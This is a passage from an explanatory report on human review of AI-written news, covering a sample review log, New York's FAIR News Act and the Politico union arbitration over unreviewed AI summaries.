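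More detail in a review record helps only if it is hard to produce without checking the text. The experiments on review showed that written reasons, edits and time spent are all weak evidence of checking. The exact source passage for a claim is better evidence, because the reviewer has to find it, although a model could fill in that field too.

The most useful records are the saved source, the model's first draft and the published text, because they let someone else repeat the check, for instance in a random audit.

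### A sample review log

This log follows the 150-word item about the bus audit from the first draft to the correction.

| Field | Example entry | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Item and model | Bus audit, 150 words; model name, version and prompt | Software |
| Source | Auditor's report, 12 pages, saved copy | Reporter |
| First draft | Saved at 15:58 | Software |
| Reviewer and task | Second reporter; read the whole report and compared every claim | Reviewer |
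| Evidence for the main claim | Exact words from the report about the 60 invoices checked and the nine without a signed route log | Reviewer |
| Errors found | One wrong number, one invented quote, one omission | Reviewer |
| Not checked | Whether the company has since found the missing logs | Reviewer |
| Sign-off | Editor's name, 16:40; approved version saved | Editor and software |
| AI changes after sign-off | Headline rewritten at 16:55; editor compared it with the report and approved it at 16:58 | Software and editor |
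| Correction | Next day, 09:20: year changed from 2024 to 2025; error was in the first draft | Editor |

The "not checked" field lets the editor ask for another check before publication. It also makes the log more believable than one that records every reviewer as having checked everything. The correction belongs in the same log because it shows that the reviewer missed an error, and the saved first draft shows that the model made it.

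At *Bergens Tidende*, spending one minute on each log entry would use up 18 of the roughly 23 minutes that AI summaries save in a day, so the software should record versions and times automatically. For a short summary, the reviewer could enter only the errors found and one source passage, and fill in the full log only for accusations, quotes and articles based on several documents.

The log should not name confidential sources. The reviewer can refer to "recording 3" instead and store the recording where only people who need it can open it.

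### New York's FAIR News Act

New York lawmakers considered requiring human review but left it out of the text they passed in June 2026, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025). The act requires a prominent label on news content that generative AI "substantially" created and that people in New York can access, unless the content is eligible for copyright registration. The state's attorney general could ask a court to stop violations, and the court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

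The bill that the New York State Senate received in July 2025 went further. It would have required a human worker to review content that generative AI had created "in whole or in material part" before a news organisation published it. The worker would have needed the authority to approve, reject or change the content. Reviewed content would still have needed a label unless it was eligible for copyright. The amended version, which BillTrack50's *NY S08451* dates to 28 May 2026, no longer included the review requirement. The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reports that the final bill passed the Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1.

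Because of its copyright exemption, the New York bill works very differently from the EU rule. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion piece from a think tank that opposes the bill, explains that a work containing AI material can be copyrighted if it reflects enough human authorship, which has to be decided case by case. A reviewer who checks every fact but changes nothing adds no authorship. The table covers articles whose original draft was written by AI.

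| What a person did with the draft | EU rule | New York, as introduced | New York, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked every fact and changed nothing | No label | Label | Label |
| Rewrote most of it without checking the facts | Label | Probably no label | Probably no label |
| Did not read it | Label | No publication | Label |

The New York bill therefore gives newsrooms a reason to rewrite drafts, but not necessarily to check them. Newsrooms could also struggle to tell which texts need a label. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the term "substantial" is too vague for daily news work (*New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, 2026).

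American journalists' unions support the bill, although their Swedish and Norwegian counterparts objected to a much milder rule. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, argues that newsrooms can now change or ignore their own AI guidelines whenever they like. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press replies that the bill would force newsrooms to publish the state's preferred message, and that the power to stop publication could invite censorship. Both are right about the rules they criticise. But a label would do little to solve the problem Schleuss describes, because it wouldn't make a newsroom keep its promise of human review.

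The FAIR News Act is not yet law. On 1 October it was awaiting a decision by Governor Kathy Hochul, who has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto it. If she signs, it takes effect 60 days later. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 23 November that she had vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users about possible errors. Hochul objected that it was inflexible and might violate free-speech protections. Opponents of the FAIR News Act make similar arguments, but the veto does not establish whether she will sign that act.

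### Human oversight in a labour contract

A union contract can make a newsroom's promise of human review enforceable without a new law. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified such a contract in 2024. It requires human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering and requires that AI to meet Politico's ethical standards, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The company must also give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI tools that materially affect people's jobs.

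The union took two products to arbitration. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. The other was the report generator for subscribers that had invented a guild of basket weavers. In November 2025 the arbitrator found that both violated the contract. Nobody edited the summaries before they appeared, and Politico did not correct their factual errors. The subscriber reports cited journalists' work but had no editorial review.

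This account comes from the union, and Ponsford (2025) also attributes the findings to it in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*. In May 2026 the NewsGuild announced that, in response to the result, Politico had agreed to shut down the report generator and not to revive the live summaries.

The case was a fairly easy test of human oversight because, on the union's account, neither product had any review before publication. The arbitrator did not have to decide whether a six-second check or a tired editor's approval would have been enough. To prevent a dispute over what counts as adequate review, a union could negotiate specific terms, such as access to the source, a maximum number of items per shift and the right to stop publication. The ruling came more than a year after the summaries appeared. Readers have no rights under such a contract, so it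 protects them only if the staff or their union enforces it.
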